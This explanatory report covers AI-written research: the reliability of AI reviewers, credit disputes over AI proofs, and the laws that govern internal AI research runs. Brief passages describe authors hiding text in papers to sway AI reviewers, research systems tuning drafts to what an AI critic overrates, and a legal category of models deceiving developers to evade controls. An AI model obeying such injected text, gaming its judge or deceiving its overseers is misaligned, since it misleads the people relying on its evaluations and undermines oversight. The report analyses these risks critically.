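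Authors can exploit these biases. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting with only superficial edits raised the overall AI score for 36% of papers. The same study found that AI scores correlated with human scores about as well as human scores did with each other. Agreement with human reviewers on ordinary papers therefore doesn't show that an AI reviewer's scores are hard to manipulate.

A dishonest author could also use hidden text to ask for a favorable review, much as ICML used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its rules. Conferences can remove hidden text before a model sees the paper, but they can't remove persuasive writing in the same way. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, Science News, July 2026) reports that AI review tools also give less diverse feedback.

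### Why nine AI reviewers can be worth only two

A conference that uses several models as reviewers can cancel out one model's errors only if the others make different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven developers differed. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

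Kohli recorded each model's answer to each question as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The correlation between two models' lists measures their tendency to fail on the same questions. The average correlation over all 36 pairs of models is the *r* in the earlier formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which gives the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth.

The statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for surveys. If each judge's error has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent judges has variance *v*/*m*, and the average of *n* judges whose errors have correlation *r* has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

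In the main test, *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. In a second test, where the models chose the better of two answers, *r* was 0.44 and the judges were worth 1.99 votes. The table shows why adding more judges helps so little.

| Judges | Independent votes if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.2 | If *r* = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

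All nine models on the panel agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, but 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. In every test, the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. People also make the same mistakes as each other, but less often. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

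Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check labels on products for sale online, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, but its 21 judges were still worth only 2.6 independent votes. King and Worthington's use of a reviewer and an AI judge from different companies is therefore a slightly weaker safeguard, which makes the former editors' agreement more important.

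None of these tasks was peer review, so the figure of two votes may not apply exactly to AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature* papers offers more direct evidence. It compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. The two criticisms were the same and concerned the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, but in only 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Together, the three AI reviewers covered 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, so an author who received only AI reviews would miss more than half of them. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticisms, because AI and human reviewers seldom made the same ones.

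Agreement between AI reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 score 75 AI-written papers. Claude's and Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.91, which the researchers take as confirmation that automated evaluation is reliable, but GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of only about 0.32 with either. Without expert ratings of the same papers, we can't tell whether Claude and Gemini both recognized good work or both gave higher scores for the same superficial features.

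### Tuning a paper to its judge

Shared errors do more damage when a research system uses an AI critic to improve its papers and another AI then grades them. Suppose a system writes ten drafts and keeps the one its critic scores highest. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error, and each of these has a standard deviation of one point across drafts.

On average, the critic will score the winning draft about 2.2 points higher than a typical draft. Only 1.1 points of this reflect better quality. The rest is error, since a draft is more likely to win if the critic overrates it. A final judge would score the winning draft 1.1 points higher than a typical draft if its errors were unrelated to the critic's, and 2.2 points higher if it made exactly the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.44, the difference would be about 1.6 points, nearly a third of it error.

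Repeated revision can make this worse. Once a system has fixed the faults it can fix, the easiest way to raise the score may be to add whatever the critic overrates, such as confident wording or a longer list of caveats. This may have happened in ScientistTwo's second round of revision, which raised its own critic's scores but not the outside reviewer's.

The same concern applies to evidence that automated research is getting better. Yamada and colleagues found that their own automated reviewer gives higher scores to papers The AI Scientist wrote using newer models. The newer models may well do better research, but they may also be better at writing papers that a model like o4-mini rates highly.

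Human authors can also tune their papers to an AI reviewer. They can't ask a conference's human reviewers to score 50 drafts before the deadline, but if the conference uses a publicly available AI reviewer, they can have it score that many for perhaps $50. Keeping the reviewer secret would make this harder, though tuning to a similar model might work well enough. Developers of AI research systems can keep one reviewer out of the revision process, as ScientistTwo's developers did, but that reviewer stops being independent once they use its scores to choose new versions of the system.

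## Authorship, credit and responsibility

A paper's byline, the list of names under its title, shows readers who contributed to the work. Employers, funders and prize committees use it to decide whom to reward. It also identifies who must answer for any errors in the paper. Human authors usually fill all three roles, so a single list is enough.

AI systems separate authorship, credit and responsibility. Claude found the August proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but it has no career to reward and nobody can penalize it for a mistake. Jarred Sumner, who set the goal, has no mathematical training and could not have answered for the argument.

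### Why journals exclude AI authors

Many journals take their authorship rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) or the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers in every field. Both bodies ruled out AI authors in the first half of 2023, after several papers listed ChatGPT as an author. ICMJE requires every author to meet four conditions. The table applies them to a paper whose only human input was a prompt.

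| ICMJE's condition | Does the AI system meet it? | Does the person who wrote the prompt meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute substantially to the idea, the data or the analysis | Yes | Doubtful, unless the prompt posed a new and specific question |
| Draft the paper or revise it critically | Yes | No |
| Approve the final version | It can produce the words, but they commit nobody | Yes |
| Agree to answer for the work's accuracy and integrity | No | Yes, but perhaps without being able to keep the promise |

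ICMJE excludes chatbots as authors because they can't meet its last condition, accountability for the work. But the person who ran the system fails the second condition, drafting or critically revising the paper, and probably the first, contributing substantially to the research. Under a strict reading, the paper therefore has no author. To publish it in a medical journal, that person would have to do more of the work or exaggerate what they did.

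Accountability is still a good reason to require a human author. A journal can retract a paper, bar its author or inform the author's employer, which gives people a reason to check their work before they submit it. Claude can answer questions about a proof, probably better than a person who only prompted it, but these penalties don't affect Claude or any other language model.

However, the argument doesn't show that everyone on a byline must be accountable. When a researcher dies before publication, journals usually let the co-authors keep the researcher's name on the paper and vouch for that person's part. A human co-author could vouch for an AI system's part in the same way, if they could check it.

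COPE gives two further reasons not to list AI tools as authors. They are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and license agreements. Conflicts of interest are a concern because a model might evaluate its own developer's products. Leaving the model off the byline doesn't remove the conflict, and readers can spot it only if the paper names the model somewhere. The copyright reason is mostly practical, and it also applies to a human author, who may own no copyright in text that a model wrote.

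These are all reasons to require a responsible person, but the AI system may still have contributed. ICMJE and COPE deal with that contribution by requiring authors to disclose how they used AI.

### Papers with AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou of Stanford and his colleagues held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring every paper to have an AI system as its first author. AI systems also did the initial reviewing. The organizers received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. Human co-authors reported how much the AI had done at each stage, and they had generally been more involved in forming hypotheses than in writing up the results.

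The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who helped review the papers, thought the ones she had read were technically correct but unimportant. In a study of car towing in San Francisco, the AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's towing fee rules. A human co-author found the mistake by checking the original source, which is the kind of work an accountable author is supposed to do. The models involved are now more than a year old, so the papers' quality is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

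The byline of the December 2026 paper on the invariant subspace problem names an internal Claude model. Go Check Yourself reports that journal review was still pending in early December. A journal that follows COPE could not publish the paper under that byline. Some of Anthropic's researchers might qualify as authors under ICMJE's rules, since they revised the text, but it is less clear whether they contributed substantially to the idea or the analysis. If someone finds an error, readers will in practice look to Anthropic for a correction.

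OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists the company as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together (European Mathematical Society, 2026). A company can be held to account, but readers can't tell from its name alone which people or which model did what.

Crediting a model doesn't always identify which version did the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) describes a preprint of 7 November that attributes a calculation only to "an internal Claude research model". Anthropic separately credited the result to Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who wanted to repeat the calculation would need to know the exact version and whether outsiders could access it.

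### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's proof also set off a dispute over credit between people. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for about a year with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic number theorist who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They describe their work as a personal collaboration and used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They started from a method Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed to show that a fluid's motion can break down under an irregular outside force.

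In mid-August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge extended this method to a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. They posted the result on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Axios reports both sides of the dispute that followed, as do Gusev and Bernal Neira, and OpenAI published its own account.

| Point at issue | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
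|---|---|---|
| What prompted OpenAI's effort | Word of his and Alpöge's progress had reached the company | A rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, which it later traced to the two men |
| Why the proof involves an outside force | He and Alpöge had chosen this route, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it | It gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, with and without a force |
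| Use of his Codex sessions | He asked whether the model had trained on them and got no answer; he doesn't know whether it did | Nobody looked at his data, and neither the researchers nor the agents saw the work before its release |
| How to share the credit | An OpenAI researcher wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because he works for Anthropic | It offered a joint announcement that would recognize the pair's priority |

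According to all the accounts, OpenAI started after hearing that others had made progress. Even a vague rumor is valuable, because it suggests that an old problem can now be solved and is worth spending millions of dollars in computing on. Authorship rules give no credit to people whose unpublished success encourages a competitor to try.

Published work could explain the choice of a forced fluid without a leak. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. According to the European Mathematical Society, OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by those two and Fan Zheng, whose work the paper cites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's approach and Buckmaster's appeared to differ. OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations also covers a different case, in which no outside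 force acts on the fluid.

This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI didn't copy the pair's proof, but it doesn't rule out a less direct influence. OpenAI conceded on 8 September that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the company later said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Outsiders can't confirm this from records of the project. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, but these would show only what the agents were told and not what the model had learned in training.

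OpenAI's published account doesn't mention the allegation about Alpöge's authorship. If the allegation is true, the researcher wanted to base the byline on employer rather than contribution, which would violate all the usual rules of authorship.

The company recognizes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and says it won't claim the million-dollar prize for Navier–Stokes. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute will assign credit under its own rules, in a process it describes as deliberately unhurried. Neither side disputes the importance of the earlier method. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

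### The Fields medalists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories argue that the race to solve famous problems harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a means of understanding it. They write that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to explain the new methods or cite earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

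Tao's signature was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI. Howlett recalls that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier (*25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, 2026). By 16 September, the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures.

Two critics responded in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, argued that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results. But he pointed out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, and thought the medalists had missed a chance to change this.

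OpenAI set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 6 October the company released its 722 papers, and the next day the Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians had founded in September, objected. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. According to the association, the advisory group had said in its first statement that AI companies shouldn't test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models at all.

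The complaint about rushed announcements is well founded. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers he and Alpöge posted, and said that outside pressure had left them no time to make the proofs readable. It is less clear that slower announcements would protect mathematicians' understanding, since they can study a proof after its release. The medalists worry that few will want to, because explaining someone else's proof has never earned as much credit as finding one.

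### Who should get the credit

One view is that AI is a tool, which authors should acknowledge but never credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and more than 2,600 people have signed, takes this position. It says that credit and responsibility belong to people in the mathematical community, and that AI may hide the collective human labor behind a result but doesn't replace it. It asks authors to disclose the tools they used, look for the sources of an AI system's ideas, and say so when they can't find them.

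This keeps responsibility clear and gives due weight to people like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It works less well when nobody on the byline had the decisive idea. The community whose work trained the model can't sign a paper, so the credit would tend to go to whoever wrote the prompt. For the August result, that would have meant crediting Sumner with a proof he couldn't have followed.

Another option is to name the AI system as a contributor and require a human guarantor who vouches for the work as a whole. Some medical journals already ask human teams to name one. For an AI-written paper, the guarantor could confirm that the references exist, that the code did what the text describes, and that any Lean statement matches the theorem it formalizes. Readers would then know both what the AI system contributed and who is responsible for the paper.

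The main objection to crediting Claude or GPT-6 is that the credit also advertises the company that sells the model. A contributor list with a fixed format would reduce this problem. It could include the model version, the steps the model carried out and what people checked, without presenting the model as a scientist. A guarantor, who takes responsibility for the whole paper, would also need enough time and knowledge to do the job.

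A third view is that the source of a result shouldn't affect its value. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim is to enlarge public knowledge, whether people or machines do it. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they valued the process of looking for one. He doesn't think this excuses poor attribution, but notes that people also take ideas from each other, sometimes without realizing it. He compares a mathematician who forgets a conversation and later "rediscovers" what they heard to a model that had the conversation in its training data.

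This view is most convincing for a proof that a computer has checked, because readers no longer have to trust the author to know that the theorem is true. It is weaker for experiments. Readers of a drug study can't repeat the measurements themselves, so they rely partly on who made them and what that person stands to lose by inventing data. Even when a theorem is correct, someone has to fix the paper if it misdescribes earlier work.

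Naming the system and requiring a human guarantor seems the best rule for most research, because authors then don't have to misstate who did the work. If nobody can act as guarantor, the honest course is to release the work as unchecked, as Gusev and Bernal Neira did with most of their output.

### The penalty for disclosing AI use

All these arrangements depend on authors being honest about their use of AI, but disclosing it can make others trust them less. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments on how people judge professors, analysts, designers and others who use AI at work. Those who disclosed it were consistently trusted less than those who didn't, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Different wordings did not remove the effect. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed them.

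The experiments did not test scientific papers, so the penalty may be larger or smaller there. But a simple calculation shows why such a penalty is a problem for disclosure rules. Suppose an author loses an amount of trust *d* by disclosing AI use and *D* by being exposed, and the chance of exposure is *q*. An author who cares only about reputation does better to stay silent whenever *qD* is less than *d*. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, the author does better to disclose only when the chance of exposure is above 50%, and detecting AI use that reliably would be hard.

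If most authors who use AI don't disclose it, readers also learn little from the absence of a disclosure. Suppose 60 of 100 authors used a model and a fifth of them disclosed it, about the rate in the experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. Then 88 authors would disclose nothing, and 48 of those, or 55%, would have used a model. Readers who took silence as a sign of human work would be wrong more often than right. The 12 authors who disclosed their use would be penalized for it.

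Rules can reduce this incentive, though probably not remove it. ICLR requires every paper to include a section on AI use, so an author who wants to hide it has to lie rather than just leave it out. Editors could also ask for information that reflects well on a careful author, such as which results a person reproduced. The penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal, but in the experiments, even people who viewed technology favorably imposed a penalty, though a smaller one.

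### Patents and copyright in the United States

US patent law requires inventors to be human, so in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court rejected two applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses them can still be the inventor, but only if that person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

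Patent rules on inventorship could matter for systems such as Robin, which proposed existing drugs for an eye disease. If nobody at FutureHouse thought of using a particular drug before Robin suggested it, it may be hard for anyone there to qualify as the inventor of that use. The Patent Office normally presumes that an application names the right inventors, and applicants who disclose what the AI did could lose the patent, so they have a reason to play it down.

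Copyright also requires a human author, as another appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over a model's output to make them its authors. People can hold copyright in the passages they write, their creative changes to a model's text, and their creative selection and arrangement of material.

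If a model wrote a whole paper from one prompt, the person who wrote the prompt may have no copyright to transfer to a journal, and anyone in the United States could reprint the text. Anthropic released its invariant subspace files under an open-source license, but a license has legal force only over material that somebody owns. Presenting a model's paper as one's own would still be plagiarism, because plagiarism is taking false credit for a work, whether or not anyone owns it.

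Neither copyright nor patent law protects a theorem. Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and nobody can patent abstract mathematics. A court couldn't have used either law to settle who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, so mathematicians have to rely on citations, prizes and the judgment of their colleagues.

### What publication counts still measure

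Universities and funders have long used the number of papers a person publishes as a rough measure of work and ability. It was never a good measure of quality, but writing a paper took months, so a long list at least showed sustained effort. That is no longer true in fields where computers can do all the work. arXiv allows each submitter 24 papers a year, which a system working at the rate of the FARS run could produce in 60 hours.

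Even a count of accepted papers partly measures how much money an author has spent and how many papers they were willing to send to reviewers, because someone with a weak system can accumulate acceptances by submitting enough papers.

Publication counts mean more where something other than writing limits output. A biologist who publishes three studies based on nine-month experiments has organized that laboratory work, even if AI wrote every word. In mathematics, a list of Lean-checked theorems shows that the results are true, but not that they are important or that the author understands them.

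Publication counts also leave out the work of checking AI output, which now takes up more of researchers' time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A researcher who spends a month finding that ten AI-written papers are wrong may have no publication to list for that work.

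Committees can ask for fewer papers and read them more closely. Since 2010, long before these systems existed, Germany's main research funder has limited how many publications applicants may list. A hiring committee could read three papers and ask the candidate why the method in each one works, what would prove it wrong and which parts a model did. That takes far longer than counting papers, but a candidate can't prepare for it by buying more computing time.

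## Which laws and rules cover research done by AI

Neither US federal law nor EU law has a separate set of rules for research that an AI system does by itself. Existing rules apply when the research involves something they already cover, such as a government grant, a human volunteer, a dangerous microbe or a model on sale to the public. Research that a company does with its own model, computers and money may involve none of these.

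### Research-integrity rules and funders

The main US rule on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, covers biomedical and behavioral research that the Public Health Service supports or has been asked to support. The Service is a group of health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, institutions that seek or receive this support must respond to allegations of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), published in the Federal Register, defines institutions to include industrial laboratories and independent researchers, so a company with an NIH grant must follow the rule for the work that the grant supports.

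A finding of misconduct requires proof that a person departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The accused must be an individual, and the final report must name whoever committed the misconduct, so investigators can't find a model guilty. If a model's output includes a made-up measurement, they have to ask what the people running the model knew.

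Acting recklessly means showing "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". A researcher who knows that audits have found made-up results in agents' papers looks reckless if they publish a hundred agent-written papers without checking any of them. A researcher who checked the papers carefully and missed one invented number probably made an honest error, which isn't misconduct. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, warns that AI may increase unintentional fabrication and plagiarism, which a rule based on intent handles poorly.

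The rule also defines plagiarism more narrowly than everyday usage, as taking "another person's" ideas, results or words without credit. A "person" can be a company but not a model, so someone who passes off a model's original idea as their own may not have committed plagiarism under this rule. They would have if the model had copied the idea from a human's paper. Disputes over authorship and credit don't count as misconduct.

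The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases, released guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. It applies the existing rule and creates no new offense. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* summarizes the main points:

- Generating or processing data with AI without disclosing it may be evidence of fabrication or falsification.
- Disclosure helps a researcher's defense but doesn't guarantee protection.
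- If an AI tool alters data, the researcher has to prove that this was an honest error.
- An invented reference may not count as fabrication, which concerns data or results, unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review.

Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* points out that the guidance doesn't specify which AI-generated materials researchers must keep. This omission is serious for research by AI agents, because their logs may be the only evidence of what happened.

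Funders add their own conditions. NIH (2026) warns that it may look into papers written entirely by AI tools, "including agents", if they might contain incorrect, misleading or copied information. NIH won't consider grant applications that AI has substantially developed, and it accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) explains that large numbers of rapid submissions could strain its review process. If NIH detects the AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to ORI, according to the University of Rochester's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*.

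NIH would reject a proposal that an AI agent wrote, but it has not announced a similar ban on an agent carrying out a project that a person proposed. It asks researchers to describe how they used AI and to confirm that the information is accurate.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science, has changed its definition of misconduct. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* gives the new wording, which applies to awards made from 8 December 2025. The definition covers misconduct that an individual commits personally or through someone or something else, and it explicitly names AI tools, so a researcher can't escape responsibility by blaming an AI agent. Like NIH's rule, NSF's applies only when the research involves public money and an individual did something wrong.

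The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) cover privately funded research too, but they aren't binding. They make researchers "ultimately responsible" for scientific output and ask them to disclose substantial uses of AI, such as developing hypotheses or interpreting data. The guidelines assume that a researcher is using AI as a tool. A note on human oversight acknowledges that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, but the guidelines don't specify how much a research agent needs. The Commission revised the guidelines in May 2026, three months after FARS began producing papers without human help. The Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* describes the changes as "targeted and technical". They include advice on AI note-takers in meetings and on hidden instructions in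 documents.

### Ethics boards and hazardous biology

Ethics boards protect the people researchers study. US federal rules require a board's approval for most government-funded research in which investigators interact with living people or use private information that identifies them. Many universities also require it for other research. When Yamada and colleagues submitted papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop with human reviewers, they got approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board. If nobody had reviewed the papers, there would have been no human subjects for a board to protect.

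The strictest US biosafety rules apply to physical materials. Under the federal Select Agent regulations, anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and name a responsible official, and people with access must pass a security check. These requirements apply regardless of who funds the work. They don't cover written methods, so an AI system can describe a method without triggering them.

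Other biosafety rules depend on funding. Institutions that receive NIH support for research with engineered genetic material must have a biosafety committee review such experiments, and the principal investigator is responsible for following the committee's requirements. A 2024 US policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous also relied on principal investigators to identify risky projects, but it applied only to federally funded work. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to replace the policy.

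These rules assume that a scientist plans an experiment and can recognize a danger before the experiment begins. But an AI agent can complete a computational study before any scientist knows its topic.

### The EU AI Act

Two exclusions in Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempt some research, but not all of it. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, if their developers created them and put them into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's model for designing proteins could qualify. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT-6 wouldn't, even when someone uses it to write papers, because its developer also sells it for other purposes.

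Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it is put on the market or into service. This clearly covers training a model and testing what it can do. It less clearly covers using a finished model to study viruses, because that research is about viruses, not the model. The Act also counts supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU as putting it into service, so a company that sets up an internal research system there may already have lost the exclusion. Losing it would have little effect, since the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include scientific research.

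The EU AI Act's more demanding duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that place them on the EU market. If a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. However, Recital 97, an explanatory passage, indicates that a model doesn't count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

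A model that writes virology papers inside the company would probably be exempt on this reading. The exemption is less certain if the papers are about how to build the company's next commercial model, because a regulator could argue that this work is essential to a product. The recital doesn't settle the point.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, so this duty can begin before the model is released. The Commission would then know that the model exists, but the notice wouldn't describe what the company uses it for.

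### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering a company's own use of an unreleased model. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

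These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must also assess the risks of internal use. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it. The risk must be foreseeable and serious, such as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The dangers listed in the law include expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

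Every three months, or at another reasonable interval, developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. At the rate of the FARS run, a system would finish about 860 papers between two quarterly summaries. The public can't request the summaries, because *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public-records law.

Other duties start only with a release or an incident. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a developer must post a report on a new model before making it available to third parties, so an unreleased model doesn't need one. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", according to BillTrack50. These incidents include physical harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model using deception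 to get around its developer's controls in a way that increases that risk. A dangerous paper that stays inside the company doesn't fit either description unless the model deceived someone to produce it.

SB 53 requires large developers to consider internal use of their models, but it does not require them to get permission for a particular run or to read what the model writes.

### The June 2026 executive order

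A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly doesn't create a licensing requirement. It covers planned releases, so a company could use a model internally for months before the 30 days began.

Federal officials have more power in practice than this suggests. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. That October, the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system. But those models were already available to customers, so the episode doesn't show that officials would know about an internal research run, let alone stop it.

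### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework with AI R&D thresholds. When a model's ability to automate AI research reaches one of these thresholds, the framework calls for extra safeguards. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Framework | AI R&D threshold | What the company has committed to |
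|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | The model can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields such as AI | Explain the risks and its safeguards in published risk reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | *High*: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical*: it fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth as long as in 2024 | *High*: stronger security. *Critical*: halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
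| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | The model makes AI progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024, or can replace any Google team working on AI at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |

These are the only rules discussed here that depend directly on a model's ability to do research. They apply before release, even if no grant, laboratory or victim is involved. Because they are based on the overall effect on AI progress, a hundred ordinary papers wouldn't trigger them. A paper on a dangerous virus would fall under the companies' separate thresholds for biological risks, which concern how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

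The company usually decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold, and it can rewrite the framework. California's SB 53 limits this freedom somewhat by requiring a large developer to follow the framework it has published and to explain any significant change within 30 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law makes the company's voluntary commitments enforceable in California, but only as the company worded them.

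### A hundred papers in one week

Suppose a large AI company in California runs an unreleased model for a week. The company uses no public money, involves no human subjects and plans to sell the model later in the United States and the EU. The model writes a hundred papers, one of which describes a way to make a known virus spread more easily. Nobody asked for this paper, and nobody reads it until the run is over.

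| Moment | Rules that apply | What no rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | SB 53 requires a framework that covers internal use; the EU may require notice that the model exists; the company's own framework may require tests of the model | Permission from anyone outside the company |
| During the week | The company must still follow its framework | A person to watch the run or read the papers; approval from an ethics board |
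| The model finishes the virus paper | The company's framework, if it covers this kind of output | A report to the state, unless there is also a critical safety incident |
| An employee finds the paper | SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger; export controls may restrict whom the company can show it to | A review by a biosafety committee |
| The company posts all hundred papers | The website's own rules; criminal law, if someone meant to help an attacker | A check for dangerous content before publication |
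| Another laboratory tries the method | Select Agent regulations, if the virus is on the list; biosafety review, if the laboratory's funding requires it | Biosafety review under these rules in a private laboratory, if the virus isn't on the list |
| A reader finds invented data in a different paper | The website's own rules | A federal misconduct investigation, because there was no grant |

The largest gap is between the third row and the fifth. At that point the model has produced something dangerous, but no one has died or handled a virus, and no one outside the company has used the model. The state may learn of the paper in the next summary, up to three months later, if the company's assessment of internal use discusses it. The assessment is unlikely to mention the paper if nobody at the company has read it.

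SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies, but mainly those whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A biologist hired to sort through the AI's papers might not be protected.

US export controls can treat unpublished instructions for working with certain pathogens as controlled technology. If an AI system writes a paper containing such instructions, the company running the system might need a license to show the paper to a foreign colleague, even inside the United States. These controls generally don't apply to information that anyone can freely read, so publishing the paper could end the restriction, but it would also give more people the method.

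Federal criminal law prohibits distributing instructions for weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent crime. An executive who posts a hundred papers without reading them has no such intent. A prosecutor would have a much better case against someone who read a paper containing such instructions and sent it to a person they knew was planning an attack.

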